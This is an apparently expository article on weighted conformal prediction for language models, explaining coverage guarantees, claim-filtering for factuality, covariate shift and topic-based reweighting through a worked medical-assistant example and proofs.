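# Weighted conformal prediction for language models when deployment prompts differ from calibration prompts

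## Coverage guarantees and what a change of prompts does to them

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for limiting how often a predictive model errs. It treats the model as a black box and needs only a set of past cases in which somebody has compared the model's output with the truth. From these it derives a cut-off that keeps the error rate on new cases below a level the user picks in advance. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the method in the 1990s, and statisticians have mostly used it for classification and numerical prediction. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, which can write fluent falsehoods, to limit the share of answers that contain any to, for example, one in ten.

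The coverage guarantee requires new prompts to resemble the calibration prompts. After a language model is deployed, users may ask questions unlike the ones it was calibrated on. Weighted conformal prediction tries to restore the guarantee by giving some calibration examples more weight than others. This section starts with the ordinary guarantee because its proof is short and the step that fails when prompts change is easy to find.

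### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction keeps the trained model fixed and uses a separate labelled set only to set a threshold. This suits language models, which are impractical to retrain for each new question. The labelled set consists of n calibration prompts whose model answers have been checked for correctness. Each prompt-answer pair receives a score, which is higher when the model did worse. The user chooses a tolerated error rate α, sorts the n scores, and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 calibration prompts and α = 0.1, the product is 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score. An error occurs when a new prompt's score exceeds the threshold. Coverage is the probability that it does not, and the method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α.

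The coverage guarantee assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This holds when all the prompts are independent draws from one source. If the new prompt's unknown score and the 1,000 known scores are exchangeable (and, for simplicity, contain no ties), the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,001 ranks. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the 901 smallest, which has probability 901/1,001, or 90.01%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) states this as a lemma about quantiles and also gives an upper bound. Without ties, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), here 90.1%, so it barely exceeds the 90% target. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model or the score, so a bad choice of either still gets 90% coverage, but the output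 that achieves it may be useless.

Equivalently, each calibration score has a mass of 1/(n + 1), the remaining 1/(n + 1) sits at infinity to stand for the unseen new score, and the threshold is the point where the mass, added up from the smallest score, reaches 1 − α. The weighted threshold replaces these equal masses with unequal ones. Because of the mass at infinity, the threshold is infinite when the calibration set is too small. With eight prompts and α = 0.1, for example, the rule requires the ninth smallest of eight scores. A finite threshold requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1).

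The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over both possible calibration sets and prompts. A team has only one calibration set and uses it repeatedly, so its actual coverage can differ from 90%. With 1,000 calibration prompts, coverage is typically within a percentage point or so of the target, but with a few dozen it can be much further off. Even with a large calibration set, some kinds of question can have an error rate far above α as long as others are far enough below it, because coverage is also averaged over prompts.

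### What the score measures

Multiple-choice questions give the simplest score. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) were early to apply conformal prediction to them, in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*. The model's probabilities for the options are easy to obtain. For instance, *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) describes an evaluation that reads off the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token for all 14,042 test questions of MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in many academic subjects. The score is one minus the probability of the correct option, so if the correct answer is B and the model gives B a probability of 0.35, the score is 0.65. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) use the same score for classification in general in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free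 Uncertainty Quantification*.

The correct option is unknown at deployment, so the procedure computes the score that each option would have if it were correct and returns every option whose score is at or below the threshold. A threshold of 0.8 returns every option with a probability of at least 0.2. An error occurs when the correct option is missing from the returned set. An infinite threshold returns all four options, which rules out errors but gives the user no information.

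Free text has no short list of options. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the first version of the method for free text, which deletes claims from a single answer. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and a scoring function assigns each claim a confidence. The scoring function that worked best in the paper samples five alternative answers to the same prompt and counts how many support the claim. The method keeps the claims whose confidence exceeds the threshold, and the language model merges them back into prose.

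The score of a prompt is the highest confidence given to a false claim in the answer. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes four claims, with confidences 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and a pharmacist finds only the third one false, so the score is 0.70. A threshold of 0.60 keeps the false claim, which is an error even though the other three claims are true. A threshold of 0.75 removes it, along with the true claim at 0.40. If an answer contains no false claims, its score is minus infinity, because any threshold is safe. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, write the same quantity as the lowest cut-off at which every retained claim is true.

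Mohri and Hashimoto keep claims whose confidence is at least the threshold, while Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, keep only those strictly above it. Exact ties are common because the threshold is the confidence of some false claim in the calibration set, and a count over five samples takes only a few values. Under the first rule, a false claim that ties with the threshold is kept, so Mohri and Hashimoto add a little random noise to break ties. The strict rule makes this noise unnecessary for the lower bound on coverage.

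An infinite threshold deletes every claim. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no falsehood, so a filter can meet any coverage target by deleting everything. Mohri and Hashimoto instruct the merging model to reply in such cases that it does not know enough, and in one of their examples the biography of a Colombian high jumper is reduced to a recommendation to use a search engine. Because coverage alone does not show whether a filter kept any claims, Chen and colleagues report the share of answers that keep at least one claim, and factuality among only those answers.

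How much text must be deleted to meet the guarantee depends on how well the confidence scores separate true claims from false ones. On mathematics problems, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4 answers without a false step from 75% to 95% while keeping most of the steps. Medical answers can require more deletion. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often one needs a shingles vaccine, and a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer. When their method lowered the guarantee to 63%, almost all of the answer remained.

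A claim counts as false here if it was labelled false. Mohri and Hashimoto annotated 50 prompts per dataset by hand, after finding extensive errors in earlier annotations by crowd workers. Cherian and colleagues needed thousands of prompts, so they had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare each medical claim with a reference answer. If a labeller systematically passes a certain kind of falsehood, the threshold will pass it too, and conformal methods can't detect the error.

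### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Exchangeability fails as soon as deployment prompts, the ones users actually send, come from a different source than the calibration prompts. The new score is then no longer equally likely to hold every rank, and the step from ranks to 901/1,001 does not go through. What can be done about it depends on which part of the distribution has moved. Write the distribution of prompts and scores as a product: how often each prompt X occurs, and how the score S falls out given that prompt,

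P(X, S) = P(X) × P(S | X).

Under covariate shift, the distribution of prompts, P(X), changes, but the distribution of scores for a given prompt, P(S | X), does not. Suppose the question "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" makes up one in a thousand calibration prompts. Then a hospital opens the assistant to patients on blood thinners, and the question makes up one in fifty. The model answers it no better or worse than before.

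Tibshirani and colleagues measured how a change in test inputs affects ordinary conformal prediction, using 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise and a coverage target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, average coverage was 90.2% when test and calibration cases came from the same pool. It fell to 82.2% when they resampled the test cases to make certain airfoil conditions more common. The prediction rule and the relation between conditions and noise were the same in both cases.

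*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) builds a comparable shift from medical questions by ranking responses on an automatic factuality score, then putting the easy cases in the calibration pool and the hard ones in the test pool. Because the ranking uses the response, this is a covariate shift only if X includes both the prompt and the response. If X is the prompt alone, the distribution of scores for a given prompt may also differ between the pools.

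Under conditional shift, P(S | X) changes. In the warfarin example, the question arrives as often as before, but the provider has replaced the model, and the new version more often includes a confident false claim in its answer. Changes much less visible than a new model can also cause conditional shift. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models fixed and varied only two settings: quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, and temperature, which sharpens or flattens its probabilities. They tested eight small language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with a target coverage of 90%. Mean coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same settings as deployment. When the settings differed, mean coverage was 63.9% and the worst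 case was 50.8%.

A change in temperature can cause such a fall in coverage. A low temperature makes the probabilities more extreme, so when the correct option is not the one the model rates most probable, its score moves towards 1 and can exceed a threshold calibrated on flatter probabilities. The same kind of mismatch produced severe undercoverage for some models and datasets and overcoverage for others, so no fixed safety margin would have suited all of them.

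Claim filters have the same problem. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics problems. Reweighting prompts cannot correct for a change of model, because it changes how much each calibration score counts but not the scores themselves. The correction requires new scores from the deployed model.

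### A medical assistant whose users change

A hypothetical medical assistant shows the size of the problem under pure covariate shift. It answers questions in free text and filters doubtful claims with a threshold for α = 0.1. The team that built it has 1,000 calibration prompts, 700 on general health and 300 on drug interactions. At the unweighted threshold, 4% of the filtered answers on general health still contain a false claim, against 24% of those on drug interactions. The overall error rate is

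0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 24% = 2.8% + 7.2% = 10%,

exactly on target. (Strictly, the 901st smallest score leaves 99 of the 1,000 calibration scores above the threshold rather than 100; the example rounds.)

Now let the deployment prompts be 30% general and 70% drug questions, with the same range of questions inside each topic:

0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 24% = 1.2% + 16.8% = 18%.

| Kind of prompt | Error rate at the threshold | Share in calibration | Share in deployment | Errors per 100 calibration-mix answers | Errors per 100 deployment answers |
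|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General health | 4% | 70% | 30% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Drug interactions | 24% | 30% | 70% | 7.2 | 16.8 |
| All prompts | | 100% | 100% | 10 | 18 |

The error rate has nearly doubled, even though the model's answers, their confidences and the threshold have not changed since the team signed off the 10% figure. If q is the share of drug questions, the error rate is 4% + 20% × q, so changing the mix alone can move it anywhere from 4% to 24%. If the share of drug questions falls to 10%, the error rate is 6%, well under the target, but the filter deletes true claims that it could have kept while still meeting the target.

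The mix matters here only because the two topics have different error rates. If both had error rates of 10%, so would any mixture of them. Language models are unlikely to have equal error rates across topics. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* reports accuracy that varies substantially between MMLU subjects, and Cherian and colleagues found that the standard filter's guarantee held much less well for biographies of obscure people than on average. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) also work with MMLU in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. They call the reliance on exchangeability a key limitation of standard conformal prediction and note that coverage often falls short of the target when calibration and deployment prompts come from different domains.

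What the team can do about this depends on the data it has. Lin and colleagues make the usual assumption that prompts from the source domain are labelled and prompts from the target domain are not. For the medical assistant, this means 1,000 calibration prompts with every claim checked, plus a log of what users are now asking. The team can also run the model on the logged prompts and record its confidence in each claim, which takes only computing time. It lacks labels for the new answers because someone with pharmaceutical training would have to check them claim by claim, and until that happens the 18% does not appear in the team's data.

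The team can see from the log that drug questions have gone from 30% to 70% of the traffic, but not whether their error rate is still 24%. That rate could change because of a model update, or because a new safety warning makes a formerly true claim false even though the system is unchanged. The team can rule out some causes by holding fixed the model version, its settings, and the programs that split answers into claims and assign confidences. Beyond that, covariate shift is an assumption that unlabelled prompts cannot confirm. If it holds, the team can reset the threshold without new labels, using the answers it has already checked and the change in how common each kind of question is.

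## The weighted threshold and why it restores coverage

The correction that Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019 keeps the calibration scores but changes how much each one counts towards the threshold. A calibration prompt counts for more if prompts like it have become more common since calibration, and for less if they have become rarer. The weighted calibration set then has the same mix of prompts as deployment. This section assumes that the team knows exactly how the mix has changed. In practice, the team has to estimate the change, which introduces errors.

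### The method

The weight of a prompt x is the density ratio

w(x) = (probability of x in deployment) / (probability of x in calibration).

A weight of 2 means that prompts like x are twice as common in deployment as in calibration. For the medical assistant, the mix of questions within each topic has stayed the same, so the weight depends only on the topic. It is 30%/70% = 0.43 for general health and 70%/30% = 2.33 for drug interactions. For continuous inputs, the weight is a ratio of probability densities instead of probabilities. The ratio is defined only if every kind of prompt that users send had some chance of appearing in the calibration set. A kind of calibration prompt that users never send causes no problem, because it gets a weight of zero.

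When a new prompt x arrives, the method adds its weight to the n calibration weights and divides each weight by the total:

p_i(x) = w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)) for calibration prompt i,

p_∞(x) = w(x) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)) for the new prompt.

The mass p_i(x) sits on the score of calibration prompt i, and the mass p_∞(x) sits at infinity, as in the ordinary method. The threshold is a weighted quantile, the smallest value at which the mass, added up from the lowest score, reaches 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, every mass is 1/(n + 1) and the threshold is the same as in the ordinary method.

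Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the threshold, because the constant cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. So the team only needs to know the ratios between the weights.

Unlike the ordinary threshold, the weighted threshold depends on the new prompt, but only through the prompt's weight w(x). A larger w(x) puts more mass at infinity and leaves less for the calibration scores, so the threshold rises or stays the same. If the mass at infinity exceeds α, the total mass on the calibration scores is less than 1 − α, so the threshold is infinite.

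### Ten scores by hand

A miniature version of the medical assistant has ten calibration prompts, seven on general health and three on drug interactions. The true weights are 0.43 for general prompts and 2.33 for drug prompts, a ratio of about 1 to 5.4. Only the ratio matters, so this example uses weights of 1 and 5, which are close enough and easier to add. The ten calibration weights sum to 7 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 22. A new general question brings the total to 23, and a new drug question brings it to 27. The percentages in the table are the cumulative share of the total weight, up to and including each score.

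| Score | Topic | Weight | Equal weights | New prompt is general | New prompt is about drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | General | 1 | 9.1% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| 0.20 | General | 1 | 18.2% | 8.7% | 7.4% |
| 0.25 | General | 1 | 27.3% | 13.0% | 11.1% |
| 0.35 | Drug | 5 | 36.4% | 34.8% | 29.6% |
| 0.40 | General | 1 | 45.5% | 39.1% | 33.3% |
| 0.45 | General | 1 | 54.5% | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| 0.55 | General | 1 | 63.6% | 47.8% | 40.7% |
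| 0.60 | General | 1 | 72.7% | 52.2% | 44.4% |
| 0.75 | Drug | 5 | 81.8% | 73.9% | 63.0% |
| 0.90 | Drug | 5 | 90.9% | 95.7% | 81.5% |
| Infinity | New prompt | 1 or 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With α = 0.3, the threshold is the first score at which the accumulated mass reaches 70%. Equal weights give a threshold of 0.60. The weighted threshold is 0.75 for a new general question and 0.90 for a new drug question. Both weighted thresholds are higher because two of the three drug prompts have the highest scores in the set, and each of them now counts as much as five general prompts.

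The difference between 0.75 and 0.90 arises because a drug question puts more mass at infinity, 5/27 (18.5%) against 1/23 (4.3%) for a general question. The model's poorer record on drug questions doesn't explain the difference, because it affects both columns equally. The extra mass has a large effect with only ten prompts. If the team asked for α = 0.1, equal weights would still give a finite threshold of 0.90, as would the weighted method for a general question. For a drug question, the 18.5% at infinity exceeds the 10% allowed, so the threshold would be infinite and the filter would delete every claim.

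### The proof

The rank argument from the first section fails when the mix of prompts changes. Tibshirani and colleagues proved the ordinary guarantee in a different way, which isolates the step that relies on exchangeability, and then replaced that step.

Suppose we know the n + 1 prompts and their scores, but not which prompt came from deployment. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, call this unordered collection the "bag" of data. If all the prompts come from the same distribution, each has probability 1/(n + 1) of being the deployment prompt. Under covariate shift, this probability depends on the kind of prompt. If a bag holds two general questions and one drug question, the drug question is the most likely to have come from deployment, because drug questions are common in deployment and rare in calibration.

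To find out how much likelier, compare the ways in which the bag could have arisen. Write P(x) for the probability of a prompt in calibration, w(x)P(x) for its probability in deployment, and P(s | x) for the probability of score s given the prompt, which is the same in both. If card i is the new one, the probability of drawing these cards is

w(x_i)P(x_i)P(s_i | x_i) × the product of P(x_j)P(s_j | x_j) over all the other cards.

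Moving w(x_i) to the front leaves a product of P(x_j)P(s_j | x_j) over all n + 1 cards:

w(x_i) × P(x_1)P(s_1 | x_1) × … × P(x_{n+1})P(s_{n+1} | x_{n+1}).

Everything after the first factor is the same whichever card is new, so the probability that card i is new is proportional to w(x_i). Dividing by the sum of all n + 1 weights makes the probabilities add up to one. For the bag of three cards, the probability that the drug question is new is 2.33/(0.43 + 0.43 + 2.33), or 73%.

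Given the bag, the new score equals s_i with probability w(x_i) divided by the total weight. Let q be the smallest score in the bag at which the cumulative probability reaches 1 − α. The new score is then at or below q with probability at least 1 − α.

The team cannot compute q because the bag includes the new score, which is unknown. It can compute the threshold t, which is the same quantile after the new score's mass is moved to infinity. Moving mass upwards can't lower a quantile, so t is at least q, and a new score at or below q is also at or below t. Coverage given the bag is therefore at least 1 − α. This holds for every bag, so it also holds on average over bags, which completes the proof.

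The derivation also shows why the method needs the covariate shift assumption. If the team replaced the model, the deployment term would contain a new distribution of scores given the prompt. The factor in front would then be w(x_i) multiplied by the ratio of the new P(s_i | x_i) to the old one, which the team could not calculate without checking some of the new model's answers.

Tibshirani and colleagues call the underlying property weighted exchangeability. Random variables have it if their joint density is a product of one weight function for each variable and a function g that ignores their order:

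f(v_1, …, v_m) = w_1(v_1) × … × w_m(v_m) × g(v_1, …, v_m).

Ordinary exchangeability is the case where every weight function equals 1. Under covariate shift, the weight function is 1 for each of the n calibration prompts and w for the new prompt. The definition also covers dependent data and cases where every observation comes from a different distribution. In those cases, finding the probability that a given observation is the new one requires summing over all the orders in which the observations could have come, which usually takes too much computation. Under covariate shift, the sums reduce to the simple division above.

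The ordinary guarantee's upper bound on coverage does not carry over to the weighted case. Without weights, the bound holds because the accumulated mass rises in steps of only 1/(n + 1). Weighted steps can be much larger, so the mass can overshoot the target by a wide margin, and Tibshirani and colleagues see no meaningful upper bound without further conditions on the weights. In the miniature example, the last drug score takes the mass from 63.0% to 81.5%, well past the 70% target, so the filter deletes more than the target requires.

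### The medical assistant reweighted

In the full calibration set of 1,000 prompts, the 700 general questions each have a weight of 3/7 (about 0.43), for a total of 300, and the 300 drug questions each have a weight of 7/3 (about 2.33), for a total of 700. The weighted set therefore has the deployment mix of 30% general questions and 70% drug questions.

At the unweighted threshold, 4% of the general questions and 24% of the drug questions have scores that are too high, which is 28 and 72 prompts. Their combined weight is

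28 × 0.43 + 72 × 2.33 = 12 + 168 = 180,

or 18% of 1,000. This is the error rate that users experience after the change, and the team has now obtained it from answers it had already checked.

To bring the rate down to 10%, the threshold has to rise. For a new drug question, the total weight is 1,002.33, and a tenth of that is 100.23. The new prompt's own weight of 2.33 is placed at infinity, which leaves at most 97.90 for the calibration scores above the threshold. Suppose 14 general questions and 39 drug questions score above some higher threshold. Their combined weight is 14 × 0.43 + 39 × 2.33 ≈ 97, which is within the limit. If the threshold is itself a drug question's score, lowering it to the next score would raise the weight above it to about 99, which is over the limit. The weighted threshold is then the 947th smallest of the 1,000 calibration scores, while the unweighted one was roughly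 the 900th.

For a new general question the limit is 99.61, so the method can take that one step down, to the 946th score. With 1,000 prompts and moderate weights, the threshold barely depends on the new prompt. A team that prefers a single threshold can use the largest weight in place of w(x) for every prompt. The guarantee still holds, because a larger w(x) never lowers the threshold. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) instead gets a single threshold by leaving out the mass at infinity. Leaving it out can lower the threshold but never raise it, so this method needs a separate allowance for the finite sample.

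At the 947th score the error rate is 2% for general questions and 13% for drug questions, and the deployment error rate is

0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 13% = 0.6% + 9.1% = 9.7%.

The new threshold lowers the error rate by removing more text, and it suits only the new mix of questions. If traffic returned to 70% general questions, the error rate would be 5.3%, well below the target.

### Experiments with known and estimated ratios

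Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on the shifted airfoil data, where ordinary conformal prediction had reached only 82.2% coverage against a target of 90%. The task is to predict an airfoil's noise from five measurements, such as frequency and angle of attack. In each trial they used a quarter of the cases to fit a linear regression, a quarter to calibrate its prediction intervals and half to test them. They created the shifted test set by resampling from the test half, with probabilities proportional to an exponential function of two of the measurements. Because they chose this function, they knew the true density ratio.

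Weighting by the true ratio raised average coverage to 90.8%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial than it had without a shift, because the weighted threshold depends mostly on fewer calibration cases.

The ratio was also estimated from the measurements alone, without the noise values of the shifted cases. Two estimators, a logistic regression and a random forest, each gave average coverage of 91.0%. The logistic regression had an advantage because its formula has the same exponential form as the constructed shift. The random forest matched its average coverage without this advantage, but its intervals varied more in length, and some were much longer. In about 2% of cases, the random forest gave a probability of 1 that a point came from the shifted set, which implies an infinite weight, so its probabilities were limited to between 0.01 and 0.99.

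More recent simulations in *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) agree with this result. The calibration inputs come from a normal distribution, and the test inputs come from one whose standard deviation is 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times as large. With ten input dimensions and a sample size of 500, the unweighted methods could miss the coverage target substantially when the standard deviation changed, and their weighted versions recovered it.

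Neither experiment involves text. A prompt has far more than ten dimensions, and Lin and colleagues consider weighted conformal prediction fundamentally limited for such inputs because the ratio can become so unbalanced that the method returns every possible output. The proof still holds in that case, since a set that contains every output contains the right answer, but users learn nothing from it. For a language model, the experiments therefore support the method mainly where a few categories can describe the shift, as they do for the medical assistant.

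### Errors that are not all or nothing

Coverage treats an answer with one false claim the same as an answer with five. A team may prefer to limit the average amount of error. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to other measures of error, called losses. A loss L(λ) depends on the threshold λ. It must have an upper bound B, never rise as λ rises, and be no more than α at the highest threshold. It must also be right-continuous, a technical condition on its value exactly at a jump. For the claim filter, a suitable loss is the number of false claims that the filter keeps, divided by the number of claims in the original answer. This loss lies between 0 and 1, and deleting more claims never increases it.

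The weighted version of the rule picks the smallest λ for which

(w(x_1)L_1(λ) + … + w(x_n)L_n(λ) + w(x)B) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)) ≤ α.

This is a weighted average of the losses on the calibration prompts and the new prompt, with the new prompt's loss set to B, the worst possible value. If no λ satisfies the condition, the rule uses the largest λ available. If the shift is a covariate shift and the ratio is known, the expected loss on a new deployment prompt is at most α. The proof is the same as the card argument, with losses in place of scores. If the loss is 1 when the score exceeds λ and 0 otherwise, then B is 1 and the rule gives the weighted threshold from above, so the term w(x)B plays the same role as the mass at infinity.

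The condition that the loss never rises excludes a measure that many teams would choose, the share of false claims among those the filter keeps. The answer about a medicine in the first section has four claims, with confidences of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and only the third is false. At a threshold of 0.30 the filter keeps all four claims, and a quarter of them are false. At 0.60 it deletes the true claim at 0.40, and the share of false claims rises to a third. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a loss that violates the condition can have an average arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with its highest value at any threshold from λ upwards, but the result is useful only if the original loss rarely rises.

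The weighted rule has less experimental support than the unweighted one. All the paper's experiments, including one on question answering, split a single pool of data at random, so none tests a shift. The paper notes that a classifier can estimate the ratio from unlabelled data, but leaves the full study of estimated ratios to future research. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) still describes the case of estimated ratios as open, and offers bounds that depend on the error in the weights. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends weighting to non-monotone losses, and likewise finds that a finite-sample guarantee requires further control of the errors in estimated weights.

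### The exact guarantee

The theorem states that

P(S_new ≤ t(X_new)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X_new is a deployment prompt, S_new is its score and t(X_new) is its threshold. The probability covers the draw of all n calibration prompts together with the draw of one deployment prompt. For the medical assistant, this means that if many teams each collected their own 1,000 calibration prompts and each answered one new question, at most about one in ten of those answers would contain a false claim.

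Like the ordinary guarantee, this one holds on average and may not hold for a particular topic. After reweighting, drug questions still have an error rate of 13%, which the 2% rate on general questions offsets in the average. Cherian and colleagues warn that guarantees of this type can hide systematically worse performance on the most safety-critical questions. Their own method can target coverage within groups specified in advance. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual prompt without strong assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, when inputs vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee for all distributions must give intervals of infinite expected length.

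The guarantee also does not ensure coverage for any particular calibration set. Pournaderi notes that even without a shift, a threshold from a large calibration set gives coverage below the target about half the time, usually by a small amount. Weighting generally makes the shortfalls larger, because the weighted quantile can vary more from one calibration set to the next. A team that wants assurance about its own calibration set has to set its target higher than the coverage it needs.

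Finally, the deployment mix must not depend on the calibration results. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard covariate shift assumes a test distribution fixed in advance. Suppose the hospital sees from the calibration scores that the assistant did well on questions about blood thinners, so it opens the assistant to patients who take them. Those scores may have been good partly by luck, in which case the hospital has sent more traffic to questions where calibration overstates the assistant's performance. The proof fails even if the weights match the new mix perfectly, because the deployment prompt is no longer independent of the calibration draw.

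## Weights from topic proportions

The previous section assumed the medical assistant's topic shares were known. In practice the team has to estimate them, most simply by sorting prompts into named topics and counting the prompts in each. The team can then use one weight per topic instead of a separate ratio for every possible prompt.

### From topics to weights

The team first writes a list of topics such that every user prompt belongs to exactly one. Good topics separate questions the model answers well from those it answers badly, because a shift in prompts between topics with equal error rates does no harm. The team should fix the list before looking at the calibration scores, since the guarantees below assume the topics are fixed in advance.

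Next, a topic classifier assigns one topic to every calibration prompt and every prompt in the deployment log. It can be a small trained model, or a language model that receives the list and picks one entry. The team then counts. If topic k makes up a share p_k of the calibration prompts and a share q_k of the log, every calibration prompt in that topic gets the weight

w_k = q_k / p_k.

Suppose for now that the classifier makes no mistakes. It finds 300 drug questions among the 1,000 calibration prompts and 1,400 among 2,000 logged deployment prompts, which gives the same weights as before, 2.33 for drug questions and 0.43 for general health. The estimated share of drug questions in deployment, 70%, has a standard error of about one percentage point.

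The calibration shares should come from the calibration set itself, even if the team has another sample from the same source. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, compared the two options in simulations with five groups, 100 calibration cases and a coverage target of 80%. Shares from a separate sample of 100 tended to give coverage below the target, while shares from the calibration set did not, because they correct for chance imbalances in that set. If 330 of the 1,000 calibration prompts happen to be drug questions, each one's weight falls to 70%/33% = 2.12, and together they still carry 70% of the total weight. With weights of 2.33 and 0.43 from another sample, they would carry nearly 73%.

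### What has to stay the same within a topic

Topic weights are correct if the scores within each topic have the same distribution in calibration and deployment. This holds when the mix of questions within each topic has not changed and the model answers each question as it did before. This condition is stronger than covariate shift, which allows any change in the mix of questions.

Harder questions under the same label break it. At the weighted threshold from the previous section, drug questions had an error rate of 13%. Suppose that 80% of the calibration drug questions ask about two medicines and have an error rate of 8%, while the other 20% ask about three or more and have an error rate of 33%:

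0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 33% = 13%.

The hospital's new patients take more medicines, so in deployment the two kinds are equally common. The error rate on drug questions is now 20.5%, and the overall rate is

0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20.5% = 15%,

although the team counted the topics perfectly. The model answers each individual question as well as before, so this is still a covariate shift, but the topic is too coarse to capture it. Splitting drug questions by the number of medicines would fix the problem. The log can reveal this kind of change without any checked answers, for instance if the average logged drug question names more medicines than the average calibration one.

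### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A real topic classifier mislabels some prompts. Suppose it recognises 80% of drug questions and also labels 10% of general questions as drug questions:

| Label from the classifier | General questions | Drug questions |
|---|---|---|
| General health | 90% | 20% |
| Drug interactions | 10% | 80% |

In the log, where 70% of prompts are drug questions, the classifier applies the drug label to

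0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59%.

In the calibration set, it applies the label to 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%. Dividing these shares gives a weight of 59/31 = 1.90 for prompts with the drug label and 41/69 = 0.59 for the rest. Out of every 100 calibration prompts, 24 are drug questions with the right label and 6 are drug questions with the wrong one, so drug questions carry

24 × 1.90 + 6 × 0.59 ≈ 49

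of the 100 units of weight. The weighted calibration set is 49% drug questions, when it should be 70%.

As a partial remedy, the people who check the calibration answers can also record each prompt's true topic, which takes little extra work and removes the topic errors from the calibration set. If the team still uses the log's 59% without correcting it, drug questions make up 59% of the weighted set.

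Both mixes give thresholds that are too low. The table assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's errors within a topic, and that error rates fall evenly between the two thresholds calculated earlier.

| Source of the topic shares | Drug questions in the weighted set | Error rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| True topics in both sets | 70% | 10% |
| True topics in calibration, classifier labels in the log | 59% | 11% |
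| Classifier labels in both sets | 49% | 13% |

The team can recover the true share from the classifier's own error rates. The first table is a confusion matrix: each column gives the labels that the classifier assigns to prompts of one true topic. If q is the true share of drug questions in the log, the share with the drug label is 10% × (1 − q) + 80% × q. Setting this equal to the observed 59% gives

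q = (59% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 70%.

With more topics, this becomes a system of linear equations. If μ is the list of observed label shares, C is the confusion matrix and q is the list of true shares, then μ = Cq, so q = C⁻¹μ. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed this correction for classifiers in general in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, motivated by medical diagnosis. In their setting, the frequency of each disease changes but the symptoms it causes do not. Here, topics correspond to diseases and the text of the prompts corresponds to symptoms.

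The correction works even with a biased or inaccurate classifier if two conditions hold. The matrix must have an inverse, which with two topics only requires the classifier to apply the drug label to drug questions and general questions at different rates. The classifier's error rates must also be the same in the log as in the calibration set, which follows if the mix of prompts within each topic is unchanged. The harder drug questions above could therefore raise the assistant's error rate and also make the correction inaccurate, by changing how often the classifier labels drug questions correctly.

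As *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) notes, the confusion matrix depends only on the source distribution, so the team can estimate it from calibration prompts with known topics. The classifier must not have been trained on those prompts, or its error rates will look too low.

*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) points out that inverting the matrix can magnify small errors. In the example, the correction divides by 80% − 10% = 70%, so an error of one point in the observed share becomes 1.4 points in the estimate. If the classifier applied the drug label to 55% of drug questions and 45% of general ones, the same error would become ten points. Errors in the matrix also affect the estimate. If the team believed that the classifier recognised 75% of drug questions when it actually recognised 80%, it would estimate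 their share as 49/65, or 75%. The formula can give a negative share, such as −3% if only 8% of the log had the drug label.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a penalty that limits such errors by pulling the estimated weights towards 1. This makes the weights more stable but causes them to understate large shifts.

### Prompts that belong to several topics

Many classifiers output probabilities instead of a single label. They might give a question a 60% chance of being about drug interactions and a 40% chance of being about general health. If these probabilities are right for the calibration mix, the prompt's exact density ratio is the average of the topic weights:

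w(x) = 0.6 × 2.33 + 0.4 × 0.43 = 1.57.

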